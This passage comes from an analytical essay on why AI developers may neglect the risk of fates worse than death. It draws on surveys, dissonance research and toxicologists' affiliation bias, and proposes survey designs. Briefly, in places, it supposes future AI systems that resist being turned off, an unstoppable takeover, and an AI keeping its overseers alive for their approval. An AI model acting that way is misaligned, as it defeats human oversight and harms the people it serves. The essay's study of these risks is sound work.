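Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also worries mainly about what people will do with AI. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will influence all the information people receive. He considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. If he is right, there are far fewer ways an AI could target someone on its own initiative, but a human ruler could still use an obedient AI to do so.

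In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asks for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr. SMARTmania reports that Altman agreed. Irving replied that this was too little, that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another, and that they could stop on their own. Both measures might reduce s, but the evaluators would need to look for the kinds of failure that make someone a target.

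### Interpreting what people leave out

Developers may say nothing about fates worse than death because they judge the risk negligible, have never considered it, or have never been asked. They may also take it seriously but fear that colleagues or journalists would laugh at them. The reason matters because a developer who has examined the risk and found it tiny may have good reason to ignore it when weighing the gamble, whereas one who has never thought about it has not made that judgement.

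The surveys clearly support one part of this, which is that nobody asked about s separately. AI Impacts participants had no separate place to record whether they believed s was one in a billion or 1%. The group's *FAQ* stresses that its questions about extinction-like outcomes gave similar results across different wordings. That is some reassurance about those answers, but every version put all such outcomes together.

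Some evidence also suggests that many AI experts have not thought much about fates worse than death. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many highly skilled researchers knew little about the central concepts of AI safety. Someone who has never encountered the usual arguments for extinction is unlikely to have worked through the less familiar argument that survival could be worse. But the survey covered AI experts in general, and safety staff at frontier laboratories should know the usual arguments well.

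Some laboratory staff must at least have encountered the idea of fates worse than death. OpenAI published an account of its own sign flip, and Kokotajlo, who later left the company, estimated the probability of a far more serious one. According to SMARTmania's description of his interview with Palisade, he talked about an AI with almost godlike power that probably nobody would control, but did not mention his earlier estimate.

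His case shows that someone can consider an outcome worse than death and not mention it in a public warning, but it does not show why. He may have thought that 1 in 30,000 was too small to bring up beside a much larger risk of losing control, or the subject may never have come up in the conversation.

Fear of ridicule is harder to establish. Nanda told an interviewer, under his own name, that at least a 10% chance of extinction was an absurdly high number. Hubinger and Williams also gave high estimates while working for the companies concerned. All three were evidently willing to say things that many outsiders find outlandish, but the heads of their laboratories had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. A developer who wanted to talk about being kept alive by an AI would have no such precedent.

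Almost a quarter of the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, even though the letter asked only for help with pacing AI development. Those employees may have worried about embarrassment, their jobs, harassment or unwanted attention from journalists, but it's impossible to tell from the list which reasons applied.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations with a better survey. They could ask staff to divide their probability of a very bad outcome between death, survival in a life they would still want, and survival in a state worse than death. The form should accept numbers such as 1 in a million, because allowing only whole percentages would turn most answers into zero. Researchers could then ask whether staff had considered the last possibility before, to separate people who had dismissed it from those thinking about it for the first time.

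Researchers could also check whether embarrassment keeps staff from mentioning fates worse than death. They could show one randomly chosen group four worries about AI and ask how many each person shares, but not which ones. A second group would see the same list plus a fifth worry, about surviving in a state worse than death. If the first group shares 1.8 worries on average and the second shares 2.0, about 20% of staff probably have the fifth worry. If only 5% admit to it when asked directly, that would suggest people are hiding it. If about 20% admit to it, embarrassment probably explains little of the silence.

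## Why insiders may discount such outcomes

Even if a better survey found that laboratory staff give fates worse than death almost no weight, it would not show whether they have good reason to. Research on chemical workers, toxicologists and people facing vivid risks suggests several ways that people close to a danger can misjudge it. None of this research involved AI developers, so applying it to them requires extra assumptions.

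### Comforting beliefs about dangerous work

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with their choices. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built it into a model of hazardous jobs. They assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some control over what they believe, and tend to keep the beliefs they adopt. In a summary by FEE, a free-market think tank, higher wages attract workers to a dangerous job, the workers persuade themselves that it is safe, and they then don't buy the available safety equipment.

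A worker can benefit from believing that a dangerous job is safe. Suppose the job carries a 1% chance of an injury that would cost the worker $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. Equipment that removes the danger will become available later for $400. A worker who admits the danger will buy it and gain $600, but must live with the fear until then. If they would pay more than $600 to avoid that fear, the false belief leaves them better off.

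The less influence developers have, the less they lose by holding a comforting belief. In the earlier example, a staff researcher who shifted a one-in-a-million chance from the targeted outcome to success gained about one day at L = 1,400. If dread made each year 1% worse, that researcher would lose the equivalent of more than three days a year, so forgetting the danger would benefit them more than reducing it. An executive who could remove a one-percentage-point risk stood to gain 28 years, which is more than most people would lose to worry. The model therefore predicts that comforting beliefs are more common among junior staff than among executives.

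This applies only to developers who have imagined becoming a target and been frightened by it, because others have no fear to remove. The belief must also be easy to change, which is plausible because nobody can check an estimate of s.

It is harder to explain why so many staff openly put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, since people who chose their beliefs for comfort would presumably deny that too. They might take comfort in another belief, such as the one Coxon described at Anthropic, that no competitor would act as responsibly. But a theory that can explain both denial and admission doesn't predict much about s.

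In a later paper, *Crime and Punishment Again* (1986), Dickens argues that when penalties are mild, people may have to talk themselves into thinking that crime isn't worth it, whereas a severe penalty is reason enough to avoid it. By analogy, a developer who joined for an enormous salary may have less need to deny the danger of the work than one who found the decision difficult.

Studies of real workers don't suggest that they deny danger altogether. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites findings that workers perceived more risk in more dangerous industries, and that those who perceived risk earned higher wages. But workers could rank industries correctly and still underestimate the danger in all of them. *Risk without reward* (Dorman and Boden, 2023) also disputes the stronger claim that higher wages fully compensate workers for the risks they take.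 The evidence is even less reassuring for AI, because developers have never seen anyone become an AI's target and so can't learn from such a case the way a chemical worker can learn from a colleague's injury.

### Experts and their employers

Toxicologists are a closer comparison than factory workers, because their job is to judge risk. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than did those in universities or government, a difference the researchers called affiliation bias.

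The clearest difference was over the statement that if a study finds a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later sent the same question to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and 150 replied. The researchers repeated it in Britain for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), and 312 of 857 members replied.

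| Survey | Industry staff who agreed | University staff | Government staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British survey included roughly 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

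A second question gives more reason to suspect bias in the British result. Among industry toxicologists there, 51.7% thought animal tests in general reliably predict human reactions, compared with 36.9% of academics. The industry group's agreement dropped by 22 points when the question was about a test that had found cancer. This could mean they doubted the evidence because it was bad for their employers. But agreement also fell by 15 points among government toxicologists, whose employers did not sell chemicals.

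Other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. Women rated risks higher than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the British academics but only 22.9% of the industry staff. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of testing. Industry may also employ people who worry less about risk in general. Academics were more likely to rate alcohol and suntanning as moderate or high risks, and a chemical company has no obvious reason to want its staff to worry less about suntanning.

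Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, found that 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company rated risks even lower than British toxicologists did. If AI companies were similar, executives would be less worried than their technical staff, which is the opposite of what the dissonance model predicts. However, 19 people at one company are weak evidence. STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) covers 937 American toxicologists but gives no breakdown by employer, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

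Neil and colleagues think that affiliation bias arises naturally from scientific ambiguity. If so, it could be stronger among AI developers, who have far less evidence about s than toxicologists have about chemicals. But developers who underestimate s endanger themselves, while industry toxicologists who underestimate a risk may mostly endanger strangers. Nielsen (2025) makes a similar point about extinction in *ASI existential risk*. He calls it too glib to explain the disagreement by short-term self-interest, because people who dismiss the risk have far more interest in staying alive than in making money.

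### Who joins and who stays

A laboratory's staff could seem unconcerned even if nobody there had ever changed their mind. Suppose that 10% of the people a company would like to hire think s is high enough to worry about. If 80% of them refuse to join or soon leave, and only 20% of everyone else does, worried people will make up

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72) ≈ 2.7%

of the staff. A newcomer might take that near-consensus as evidence that the risk is negligible, although it mostly reflects who was willing to work there.

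Everyone's estimate of the risk contains some error, and people whose estimates are too high are more likely to avoid working at AI developers. The staff's average estimate would therefore be too low even if people in the wider field were right on average.

Lynn (1986) suspected something similar in occupational health, based on responses to a proposed American rule on workplace carcinogens. Scientists' views on regulation seemed to influence which scientific assumptions they favoured, and those views seemed to vary with their employer. Nielsen suspects selection of this kind at AI companies, even among people who work on safety. He argues that people who get these jobs are likely to hold roughly the beliefs the market rewards, and that they should not mistake this for being right.

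But worry about AI also draws people into the laboratories. A company that recruits many people like Nanda, who stays to reduce the risks, could end up more worried than the wider field. Its staff might then be more concerned about extinction but no more concerned about fates worse than death, because few people seem to take a job to prevent those.

Insiders can also recognise a danger and stop. Nielsen describes scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that human immune systems might not recognise. Many of them jointly published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They acted before anyone had made such an organism or built a large industry around it, whereas AI developers can no longer act that early.

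### Distress and embarrassment

Nielsen writes that people also dismiss extinction from AI because the idea is strange and mass death is unpleasant to think about. Both reasons should apply more strongly to the targeted outcome, which is less familiar than extinction and more disturbing to imagine happening to oneself.

A developer who changes the subject whenever these outcomes come up may never form any estimate of s, even a wrong one. The practical result is similar to that of a false belief, because the developer won't check whether a safety test covers the outcome. But better evidence, which might correct a false belief, won't help a developer who avoids looking at it.

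Embarrassment mainly affects what people say. A researcher who wants another month of testing is more likely to get it by citing biological weapons than by describing an AI that keeps its overseers alive for their approval, which colleagues may dismiss as science fiction. Each person can have a good reason to keep quiet, but new staff then never hear about the possibility and may conclude that their colleagues have examined and rejected it.

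### What happens when people imagine the outcome

Other research suggests that a developer who did picture the outcome clearly might give it too much weight. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% when either prize was certain, but by 70% when either prize had only a 1% chance. The kiss apparently kept more of its appeal than the money did when the chance of getting it was small.

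This result did not replicate when Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. In their sample, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the work on electric shocks, which is closer to the developer's situation because it concerns something people want to avoid.

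The idea itself has some better support. *Money does not stink* reports an experiment in which people gambled with real unpleasant smells and with real money, in amounts matched to what each person would pay to avoid the smell. Participants were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with smells than with money. But a bad smell lasts a few minutes, and no experiment could ethically test anything much like a fate worse than death. The probabilities in such experiments are also usually far larger than 1 in 30,000.

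The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotion can make people ignore probability altogether, which he calls probability neglect. His essay quotes a description of Americans rushing to get an antibiotic to protect against anthrax, though most experts considered it unnecessary. A developer who reacted to s this way might treat a probability of 1 in 30,000 as if it were 1 in 1,000. At L = 14 million, the expected loss would rise from 467 QALYs to 14,000, and never launching would look better than launching.

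Feelings could also bias developers towards optimism. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) replicated a finding that people judge a technology to be less risky when they learn that it has greater benefits. The prospect of a 1,400-year life might similarly make s seem smaller to a developer, even though the size of the benefit is no evidence about the risk.

Staff might therefore be divided between a majority who never picture the outcome and a few who can't stop thinking about it. An average of their estimates would describe neither group. Having thought about the outcome more doesn't necessarily make the frightened few more accurate.

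### The case that insiders are right

Experts often worry less than outsiders because they know more. Toxicologists know that the harm a chemical does depends on the dose, so an industry toxicologist who worries less than the public is usually not deceiving themselves. In the original American research, fewer than half of the public in Portland, Oregon, and under a quarter in a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. Among the Canadian toxicologists, 84% rejected the claim that an exposed person will probably get cancer some day.

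Developers may have similar knowledge about s. They know how often training runs fail, how quickly colleagues notice a reversed reward and how a company shuts down a faulty model. Someone who has watched dozens of harmless failures may reasonably think that most routes to the targeted outcome require an implausible series of mistakes. Developers may also have thought carefully about s and decided to ignore it, for the reasons discussed earlier for setting aside very small probabilities.

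But this knowledge is about today's systems, and s depends on future ones that might be able to resist being turned off. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, citing his expertise in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was an expert in explosives, but his expertise did not cover this new kind of weapon.

Toxicologists also disagree widely when they see the same data. Slovic and colleagues showed them results from four animal studies of one chemical and asked how strongly each one indicated that the chemical causes cancer. Only eight people in the Canadian survey and eight in the British one matched the official American panel's judgments on all four. Developers have no comparable studies of s, so a shared low estimate among them would need an explanation other than evidence. They might all find the argument for indifference convincing,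 and outsiders can judge that argument too.

### Separating bias from knowledge

Comparing current staff with outsiders can't separate these explanations, because all of them could produce the same gap. To tell them apart, researchers could ask everyone who receives a job offer from a frontier laboratory to estimate s before they accept or decline, then ask them all again a month later, a year later and after any of them leave.

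| Explanation | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Estimates change gradually as people learn how the systems work | They keep what they learned, so estimates change little |
| Comforting belief | Estimates fall soon after people accept the job | Estimates rise again |
| Selection | Individual estimates don't change, but those who declined the job had higher ones | Individual estimates don't change, but the most worried people are the first to go |
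| Embarrassment | People say less in public than in anonymous answers | The difference shrinks |

Someone might resign because their estimate rose, which would look the same in the results as a comforting belief wearing off after they left. Researchers should therefore concentrate on people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a layoff or a partner's move. Former staff who still own shares in the company may still have a reason to believe that its work is safe, so researchers could compare their answers from before and after they sell. The questions must also be worded the same way each time, because wording can greatly affect the answers.

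Asking engineers about each route to the targeted outcome separately would help show whether knowledge explains the change in their estimates. A year inside a laboratory could teach an engineer a lot about whether colleagues would catch a reversed reward, but very little about whether a cruel ruler would seize an obedient AI, so new knowledge should change the first estimate much more than the second. If both fall by the same amount within weeks of accepting the job, the engineer has probably found a more comfortable way to think about the risk.
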